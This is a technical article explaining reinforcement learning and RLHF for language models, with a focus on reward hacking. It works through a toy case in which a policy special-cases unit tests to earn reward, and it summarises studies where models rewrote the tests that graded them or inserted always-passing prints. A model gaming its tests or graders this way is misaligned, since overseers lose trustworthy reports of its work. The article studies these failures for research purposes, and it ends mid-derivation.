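# Reinforcement learning for research on reward hacking and RLHF

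## Reinforcement learning terms applied to a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Unlike supervised learning, it doesn't need the right output for every training example. Early RL research focused on games and robots. In 2022 OpenAI applied RL to a language model at scale with InstructGPT, and it has since become a standard late stage in building chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

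In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model's answers are scored by a network trained on people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead scores them with a check, such as running tests or comparing a final answer with a known one. Both use the same algorithms. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the two dominant ones, PPO and GRPO, as "only a narrow slice of what RL offers". Most research on preference training and its failures assumes these two algorithms and the vocabulary below.

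### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot is crossing a room to reach a door. Its *state* at step $t$, written $s_t$, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position. An *action* $a_t$ is a step in some direction. The *transition* rule determines the next state from the current state and action, sometimes with an element of chance, as when the robot slips on a wet floor. The robot receives a *reward* $r_t$ after each action, perhaps 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the part that training changes. An *episode* is one complete attempt, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

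The *return* adds up the rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts for 0.729 now. States, actions, transitions, rewards and discount together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim of RL is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

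### The same terms for text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each term has a counterpart:

| Term | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt plus all tokens so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | Append that token to the text |
| Policy | The language model's probabilities for the next token |
| Episode | One answer, from the first token to the end-of-sequence token or the length limit |
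| Reward | 0 at every token except the last, then one score for the whole answer |
| Discount | Usually 1 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of available actions at 32,000 to 128,000, the size of a typical vocabulary. It also notes that a separate policy network is unnecessary, because the model already outputs a probability for every possible next token.

Transitions in this MDP are deterministic, unlike those in robotics, which are usually noisy, so all the randomness in generation comes from the policy. If the same prompt earns a reward of 1 on one try and 0 on the next, the cause is sampling or an inconsistent grader. This no longer holds for agents that use tools such as a search engine, because the search results enter the state without the policy having generated them, and the same query may return different results tomorrow.

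In a game the environment decides when play stops, but a language model policy ends its own episode by emitting the end token, so training changes episode length, which in turn affects training. Training systems also impose a hard cap on length. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert warns that a reward model gives unpredictable scores to answers that the cap has cut off mid-sentence. The usual remedy is to score only answers that reach the end token and to give the others a fixed penalty. Average reward can therefore jump simply because fewer answers hit the cap.

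The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Multiplying thousands of numbers below 1 can give a result too small for a computer to store, so people use the logarithm, the *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 make an answer with probability 0.09. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −0.11 and −1.61, which sum to −2.41. Values closer to 0 mean more likely text, but a long answer can have a very negative log-probability even when every token in it was an obvious choice.

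### One token or one answer as the action

The table describes the token-level MDP. The other common framing treats the entire answer as a single action, which makes the problem a *contextual bandit*, a name that goes back to the slot machine. A context appears (the prompt), the policy pulls one of astronomically many arms (the possible answers), a payoff follows, and the episode is over. Many RLHF methods adopt this simplification, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. Their version treats prompts as independent of one another and maximizes the expected score

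$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts.

The two framings have the same objective. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that if every token but the last earns 0 and there is no discount, the rewards in an episode sum to the answer's score. The framings differ in how they assign credit to the tokens within an answer. Lambert gives an example with two answers that score 3 and 1. Bandit-style code subtracts the average, 2, and credits every token of the first answer with +1 and every token of the second with −1. Token-level code uses a value function, a learned estimate of expected future reward from each state, and might credit four successive tokens of the first answer with 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

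In practice people mix the framings. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) see a contradiction in standard RLHF, where researchers fit the reward as a bandit score on complete answers but then run an optimizer whose value function works token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, began as a pure bandit method, and they rederive it for the token-level MDP.

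*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the bandit framing is practical because deterministic transitions leave no environment dynamics to explore. In robotics, RLHF usually treats a trajectory's score as a sum of per-step rewards, so the fitted reward can be divided among the steps that deserve it. The bandit framing prevents this by giving each answer a single score. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for restoring per-token rewards for this reason.

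When each answer gets a single score, the bandit view is the safer default for interpreting experiments. The grader scores the whole answer, so a plot that colours tokens by the credit they received doesn't show which tokens raised the score. Under bandit-style training every token in an answer has the same colour, and under token-level training the variation comes largely from the value function.

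### Why the discount is usually 1

Textbook RL often needs a discount below 1 because an episode may never end, and an endless sum of rewards could be infinite. A language model's answers end, so $\gamma = 1$ is safe. A discount below 1 can also create a strong, unintended preference for short answers. With one reward $R$ at the end of an answer of $T$ tokens, the return at the first token is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct answer of 100 tokens has a return of 0.37 at its first token, and a correct answer of 500 tokens has 0.0066. Lambert also argues that the score applies to the whole answer, so shrinking the credit of its earlier tokens has "no principled justification".

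With $\gamma = 1$, the return is $R$ at every token, regardless of the response's length. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF in this setting as a contextual bandit. This is correct as long as the only reward comes at the end.

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks use a discount factor of 1 and that few people have tried anything else. The exceptions are consistent with the arithmetic. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers the discount factor on reasoning tokens only, to make reasoning shorter. It argues that a value close enough to 1 keeps accuracy while favouring the shorter of two successful answers; below a length that varies with the problem, accuracy starts to fall. *ProCredit* (2026), which trains agents over many turns, found that discounting led to fewer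 turns and reduced accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks. The paper proves a "length tax": inserting one harmless extra turn lowers the return by a fraction $1-\gamma$ of all the discounted reward still to come. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an extra turn to reread a file, for example, loses 5% of that reward.

Lambert expects discounting to matter again for agents, because each tool call is a separate decision with its own consequences. The *ProCredit* result suggests applying it to agents with care, since hard tasks need more turns. Discounting can also affect answer length, so it is worth checking the discount before comparing two training runs by length.

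### Where the reward comes from

In RLHF the score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human or AI preferences to score answers. These preferences come from comparing answers. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. Judgements like this are much easier to collect than ideal answers written from scratch.

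To turn comparisons into scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}, \quad \text{with } \sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to the same prompt, the loss is

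$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected answers have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the last token and outputs one number, as the reward-modelling chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows in code. The same chapter also covers outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning.

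The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and average scores from two different reward models are not comparable. Because each comparison involves a single prompt, the data also do not determine the offset between scores for different prompts. If a reward model scores poetry higher on average than tax advice, the gap may not reflect any difference in answer quality.

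The second source of reward is a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer. It may compare a mathematical result with the known one, run unit tests on code or confirm that the output follows a required format. The third is a language model acting as judge. The designer prompts the model with grading instructions and uses its rating as the reward, without any preference training. Yang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of judges: they favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, and they are unreliable on complex factual questions.

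All three produce a *proxy reward*, the score that training maximizes. It stands in for the *true reward*, which is what the designers wanted the score to measure. *Reward hacking* is increasing the proxy reward without increasing the true reward, or while reducing it. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 3*, describe verifiable rewards as ground truth with less to exploit. That description is fair for an arithmetic problem with one right answer but fits a test suite less well, because code can pass tests without doing the job.

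### A three-answer example

Suppose the prompt asks for a bug fix and only three answers are possible. The first fixes the bug. The second is a failed attempt. The third leaves the bug in place but detects the inputs that the tests use and returns the expected outputs. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
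| Correct fix | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken fix | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Test special-casing | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0 |

The reference probability is the model's chance of giving each answer before RL begins. The cheat's proxy reward of 1.5 represents any flaw that scores a cheat higher than an honest solution, such as a bonus for short patches that pass the tests. If the proxy were a Bradley-Terry reward model, the cheat's lead of 0.5 would mean that judges are predicted to prefer it to the correct fix 62% of the time.

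Before training, the expected proxy reward is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.79 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1.5 = 0.215$ and the expected true reward is 0.20, so the proxy looks very accurate. Special-casing the tests has a probability of only 0.01 at this stage, but it earns the highest proxy reward. A policy that always special-cases the tests has an expected proxy reward of 1.5 and an expected true reward of 0.

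Two more quantities are easy to compute here. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The reference probabilities have an entropy of 0.55 nats. Three equally likely answers would have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and a policy that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of 0. Many papers compute entropy over the vocabulary at a single token position, so the entropy reported in a training log is usually not the entropy of whole answers.

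*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average log-ratio between the two, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose training changes the policy's probabilities from 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the sum of three terms, 0.46, −0.27 and 0.23, which is 0.42 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.33 nats, so the order matters. In RLHF, the policy in training normally comes first.

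### One pass of the training loop

Training repeats the following cycle, often for thousands of batches:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt, and store the probability of every sampled token. Each answer is a *rollout*, and the version of the policy that generated the batch is the *old policy*.
3. Score each finished answer with the reward model, verifier or judge.
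4. Run the same answers through the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before RL, to get its log-probabilities for the same tokens. The differences feed the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from that copy.
5. Convert the scores into advantages, which measure how much better an answer or token did than the policy's average.
6. Change the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. Lambert gives one to four such updates per batch as common practice.
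7. Copy the new weights to the machines that generate text, and start again.

PPO, the most demanding of the common algorithms, keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. It trains only the policy and the value function. GRPO removes the value function. In RLVR, a program can replace the reward model, and some projects also drop the KL penalty and, with it, the reference policy. Lambert gives DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as an example. With all of these changes, the policy is the only large network left. The phrase "we trained with RL" can therefore refer to quite different setups in different papers.

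The old policy and the reference policy are easy to confuse because both are earlier versions of the same model. The old policy changes every batch or every few batches, and is used to correct for samples that came from slightly outdated weights. The reference policy stays fixed in the standard setup. The divergence from the old policy can therefore be small even when the model has changed a lot since training began.

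Generation takes much longer than scoring because a model must generate tokens one at a time, whereas a single forward pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer. Reasoning models may need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, so large projects run generation and weight updates at the same time on separate hardware, and some rollouts come from weights that are several updates old. Generation and training also use different software. Han and Hu note that the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. A training run that is nominally on-policy, meaning that every sample comes from the current version of the policy, is therefore usually slightly off-policy.

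## The policy gradient: how a reward changes the weights

Step 6 of the training loop turns scores into changes in the policy's weights. In supervised training, backpropagation does this by working backward from the loss to each weight, which requires every operation along the way to be differentiable. In RL on text, two operations are not. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, and a test suite returns only pass or fail. The policy gradient is a formula that doesn't require differentiating through either one.

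### The derivation

Treat the whole answer as one action and write $\theta$ for the weights. The expected reward for a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The reward is a fixed number for each answer, so only the probabilities change with the weights:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is exact, but nobody can compute it, because the sum runs over every possible answer. To estimate it from samples, each term needs a factor $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which would make the sum an average over answers the model writes. The *log-derivative trick* supplies that factor. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and

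$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Moving the weights a small step along the vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes answer $y$ more likely. Statisticians call this vector the *score function*, which is unrelated to the score a grader gives. Backpropagation computes it from the policy alone. The reward only multiplies it, so the reward can come from a compiler, a person or a coin toss.

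The environment's terms drop out of the gradient for a similar reason. The probability of an agent's trajectory is a product of policy terms $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ and environment terms $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. As Lambert shows line by line, the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment terms have zero gradient because they don't contain $\theta$. This leaves $\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. RL can therefore train an agent to use a search engine without a model of how the search engine works.

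### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published the sampled version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It draws $N$ answers, averages reward times score function, and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} r(x, y_k)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

The name REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score function. Lambert suspects that Williams chose the word first and fitted the phrase to it afterwards.

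In code, the loss is minus the reward times the log-probability, and it is useful only for its gradient. Its value can stay flat or rise while the average reward climbs steadily, so a researcher used to supervised training may wrongly conclude that the run has failed.

### The score function averages to zero

Probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

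Adding the same number to every answer's reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is why subtracting a baseline, a typical reward, can reduce noise without changing the expected gradient. For the same reason, if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the expected gradient is zero, whether that reward is high or low.

### One update of the three-answer example

Give each of the three answers its own *logit* $\theta_i$, a number that the softmax function converts into a probability: $p_i = e^{\theta_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. Differentiating gives $\partial \log p_j / \partial \theta_i = \mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_i$, where the bracket is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the policy gradient gives a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, take as their starting point:

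$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

The mean proxy reward at the start is 0.215.

| Answer | Probability | Reward minus mean | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 0.20 | +0.785 | +0.157 |
| Broken fix | 0.79 | −0.215 | −0.170 |
| Test special-casing | 0.01 | +1.285 | +0.013 |

Special-casing has the reward furthest above the mean, but the correct fix gets a push twelve times as large. This is because the term in brackets is multiplied by the probability of the response, and the policy rarely cheats by special-casing. Early training therefore favours the correct fix, even though always special-casing would earn the most reward.

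### The late takeover

Repeating the update with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1 gives the following run. Update numbers are approximate.

| Update | Correct fix | Broken fix | Special-casing | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 230 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 760 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 850 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
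| 875 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 890 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

The true reward equals the probability of the correct fix. It stays close to 1 for more than 700 updates, then collapses within about the next 40.

This happens because the mean reward changes. While broken fixes are common, the mean is low and the correct fix scores well above it. Once broken fixes have almost disappeared, the mean is about 1, so the correct fix gains almost nothing, while special-casing is still 0.5 above the mean. The push on special-casing is multiplied by its probability, so it grows slowly while it is rare and much faster as it becomes more common.

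Mei and colleagues prove that, for three actions with rewards $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$, the best action's probability keeps rising once its ratio to the worst action's probability reaches $(r_2 - r_3) / (2(r_1 - r_2))$. With rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1, so the cheat's probability starts rising when it equals the broken fix's, at about update 230. If the cheat earned only 1.1, the threshold would be 5 and the cheat would take over later.

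Theorists usually regard this delay as a defect, because the best action in their examples is the one they want. Mei and Osband (2026) call it self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Actions worse than the current favourite pull the mean reward down, so the updates keep reinforcing the favourite. In their example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy needs over 7,000 iterations to move away from a suboptimal action. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which the best action's logit falls for a long initial period. When the highest-reward action is a hack, the same delay protects the true reward for a while. A method that escapes traps faster, such as Mei and Osband's modified gradient, should also reach the hack faster.

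### Sudden hacks in real runs

A plot of hack rate for the example would look flat and then rise sharply. The cheat was available from the start, and the sharp rise continues growth that was already under way. The cheat's probability quadrupled between updates 230 and 760, which is invisible on a linear axis but obvious on a logarithmic one. Measuring the log-probability of a known hack at each checkpoint would therefore give earlier warning than counting hacks in samples.

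There is some evidence for such precursors in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes checkpoints on a fixed set of answers that pass the proxy but fail the true check. The probe's score rises about 40 steps before the hack rate does and predicts later hacking even among checkpoints that still rarely hack.

The largest study of onset, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), uses the same three categories as the example. It covers 325 RL runs on coding problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and defines onset as the first step at which half of the rollouts hack. Runs with a higher initial hack rate did not reliably reach onset earlier. Onset also depended on the learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts, and it varied between runs with identical settings. The paper's simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller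 model, predicted the larger model's median onset with an error of 11.3%.

Competition from honest answers also affects how soon a model turns to reward hacking. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to the tests that graded them. Both started by trying to rewrite the tests, but failed because their own solutions did not pass the tests they wrote. From about step 10 they turned to solving the problems, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, the models went back to rewriting sooner. This is consistent with the three-logit formula. If the correct fix also started at 0.01, special-casing would get the larger push from the first update, 0.015 against 0.010.

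In both experiments, though, a hack and a correct solution to the same problem earn equal reward, so nothing in them directly corresponds to the cheat's 0.5 reward advantage. The hack's advantage most likely comes instead from rewriting the tests earning reward on every problem, while honest solving earns it only on problems the model can solve. A three-logit model of a single prompt can't represent this difference across problems.

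Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse equal rewards with shared weights. Let $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average score functions of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, and $q$ the share of hacks among accepted answers. That share grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top (\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

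With three independent logits, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, so hacks gain share only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers, and a rare hack would never take over. In a network, the first term can be positive because an update that favours correct answers over failures may also favour hacks over correct answers. Moya and colleagues call this leakage.

Shared weights are the main reason to distrust the update counts in the table. Deng and colleagues had to model how hacks spread from one prompt to others. Shared weights also weaken the guarantee that training ends at the highest-reward answer. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves it for actions that share features, but only under conditions on those features. The example does show that a smooth process with a fixed reward can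 produce a sudden hack, but it can't be used to predict when one will appear.

### Noise and rare rewards

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. For the correct fix, a single sample gives an estimate with mean 0.157 and standard deviation 0.32. For special-casing, the figures are 0.013 and 0.15. Averaging over samples reduces the standard error to the size of the mean after about 4 samples for the correct fix and about 130 for special-casing. Adding 10 to every reward would leave both means unchanged but raise the single-sample standard deviation for the correct fix from 0.32 to 4.3.

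If each rollout has a 0.01 probability of cheating, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Most groups of 16 therefore provide no signal about special-casing, while a group that contains one cheat pushes the policy about seven times as hard as the exact gradient would. This is one reason why hacking can start at different times in runs with identical settings, and it is consistent with what Deng and colleagues found, that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier. Noise can also leave a policy stuck on a poor answer. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes policies that by chance come to put nearly all their probability on a bad action, where both the gradient and its noise almost disappear.

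When rewards are very sparse, the gradient estimate is usually zero. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and failure earns a reward of 0, all 16 rollouts in a group fail 98% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) that, for a simplified transformer trained with REINFORCE on multi-step problems, the initial gradient becomes exponentially small beyond a critical number of steps. Mixing in problems of intermediate difficulty helps, because progress on each level makes the next learnable. If the levels are far apart, the reward plateaus and then jumps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern in several models learning legitimate programming tasks, so a sudden rise in reward is not in itself a sign of hacking.

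### When rewards barely vary

More samples cannot help if the exact gradient is itself tiny. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, a paper presented at ICLR 2024, prove that for a prompt $x$

$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le 6\, L\, \gamma_x \, \mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,]^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the answer length and $\gamma_x$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights. If the standard deviation of the reward falls by a factor of 8, the bound falls by a factor of 4. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a prompt on which the model always fails gives as little gradient as one it always solves. When all the likely answers earn about the same reward, each term in the softmax formula has either a small probability or a small distance from the mean, so the gradient is small. This happens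 during the long flat stretch in the three-answer run. At update 230, the standard deviation has fallen from 0.42 to 0.06, and no logit has a gradient above 0.003 in magnitude. A similar bound holds for PPO.

Razin and colleagues tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with low average reward and almost no variation in reward, and RL barely raised the reward on those prompts. To rule out poor sampling as the cause, they built classification tasks small enough to compute exact gradients. RL still stalled on the inputs with little reward variation, while supervised training solved them quickly.

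On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, RL alone reached a training reward of 0.10. The obvious remedies, which were higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses, all did worse. Supervised fine-tuning before RL raised the reward to 0.54, and fine-tuning for 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the inputs still gave 96% of the full benefit. Adam, the standard optimizer, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves a flat prompt's share negligible. The models in these experiments were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

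In a follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this result to RLHF. They show that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly, because ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models on a common scale, using a stronger reward model as the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were close together raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

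Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. A researcher comparing reward models should therefore measure both accuracy and the variance of scores on the policy's own samples. Variance alone is a bad guide, however. Of four public reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

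## From filtered fine-tuning to policy gradients

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers by raising their log-likelihood. A small change to its objective gives the policy gradient. Take $N$ answers to a prompt and give each one a weight $w_k$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

Training on $L$ is SFT if people wrote the answers and every weight is 1. If the current policy wrote the answers and $w_k$ is the reward, the gradient of $L$ is the REINFORCE estimate, term for term. When rewards are 0 or 1, failed answers add nothing to the sum, so a REINFORCE step is a fine-tuning step on the model's own successful answers.

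The two gradients still differ in scale, because REINFORCE divides by the number of answers sampled, while fine-tuning code usually divides by the number kept. If the code does this separately for each prompt, the expected gradient becomes $\nabla J / J$, which is the gradient of $\log J$. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time then contributes a gradient 100 times as large as it would under REINFORCE.

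Filtered fine-tuning matches the policy gradient for only one step. After that, the stored answers come from an outdated policy, and a method must either keep training on them or sample new ones.

### Methods between the two ends

| Method | Source of samples | Weight | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | All equal | Never |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The model before training | Keep correct answers, drop the rest | Never |
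| Expert iteration | Current model, often helped by search | Keep the best, drop the rest | Every round |
| STaR | Current model, one answer per problem | Keep correct answers, drop the rest | Every round |
| RAFT | Current model, several answers per prompt | Keep the highest-scoring, drop the rest | Every round |
| Reward-weighted regression | Current policy | Positive, proportional to reward | Every round |
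| REINFORCE | Current policy | Signed, usually reward minus a baseline | Every update |

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes some differences between STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) and RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) that the table leaves out. STaR goes back to the original model before each round of training, while RAFT continues from the current weights. When the model fails a problem, STaR also puts the known answer in the prompt and asks for the reasoning, so those samples are not quite what the model would write unaided.

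Every method that filters has trouble with hard prompts, because when nearly all of the model's reasoning is wrong, it takes many samples to get one that the filter accepts. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats the filter as one half of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between inferring something hidden (here, reasoning that leads to the right answer) and fitting the model to it.

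### Filtering the three answers

Suppose each round draws a very large sample and fits the policy to it completely. Each answer's new probability is then its old probability times its weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Keeping every answer with a positive reward removes the broken fix and leaves the correct fix at 0.20 and the special-casing one at 0.01, which rescale to 95% and 5%. Every later round accepts all the answers, so the policy stops changing and the true reward stays at 0.95.

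Weighting by reward multiplies the ratio of special-casing to correct fixes by 1.5 each round. Special-casing's share is 7% after one round, 20% after four, 46% after seven and 56% after eight, when it first exceeds the share of correct fixes. Keeping only one top-scoring answer from each group of four increases the share faster, to 6%, 23% and 66% after the first three rounds. The description "we fine-tuned on high-reward samples" could apply to any of the three procedures.

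Reward weighting also depends on where zero is set. If we add 1 to every reward, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.25 per round and the hack takes 14 rounds to overtake. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero, so anyone who uses them as weights has to choose one, and the choice affects how fast a hack spreads.

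*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, out of all distributions that always pass, filtering on a pass/fail reward gives the one closest in KL divergence to the sampling policy. Here that distribution is the 95:5 split, so the closest policy that always passes still cheats a small amount. Its divergence is 1.56 nats, compared with 1.61 for always giving the correct fix and 4.61 for always special-casing.

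Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under regularity conditions, policy gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges to this closest policy. They model training as a series of complete fits, but small gradient steps on three separate logits behave differently. Each step raises a passing answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so the correct fix, which starts out more probable, gains more than special-casing does. By the time the policy passes 99% of the time, the probability of special-casing has fallen to about 0.3%. In a real network, shared weights could change this result.

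### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on the RL objective

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens when a method keeps fitting old samples. The expected reward is an average over samples from the reference policy, each multiplied by a probability ratio:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, r(y)\right]$$

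Any positive number $z$ satisfies $z \ge 1 + \log z$. Putting the ratio in place of $z$ gives, for rewards that are never negative,

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\, r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \right] + \text{constant}$$

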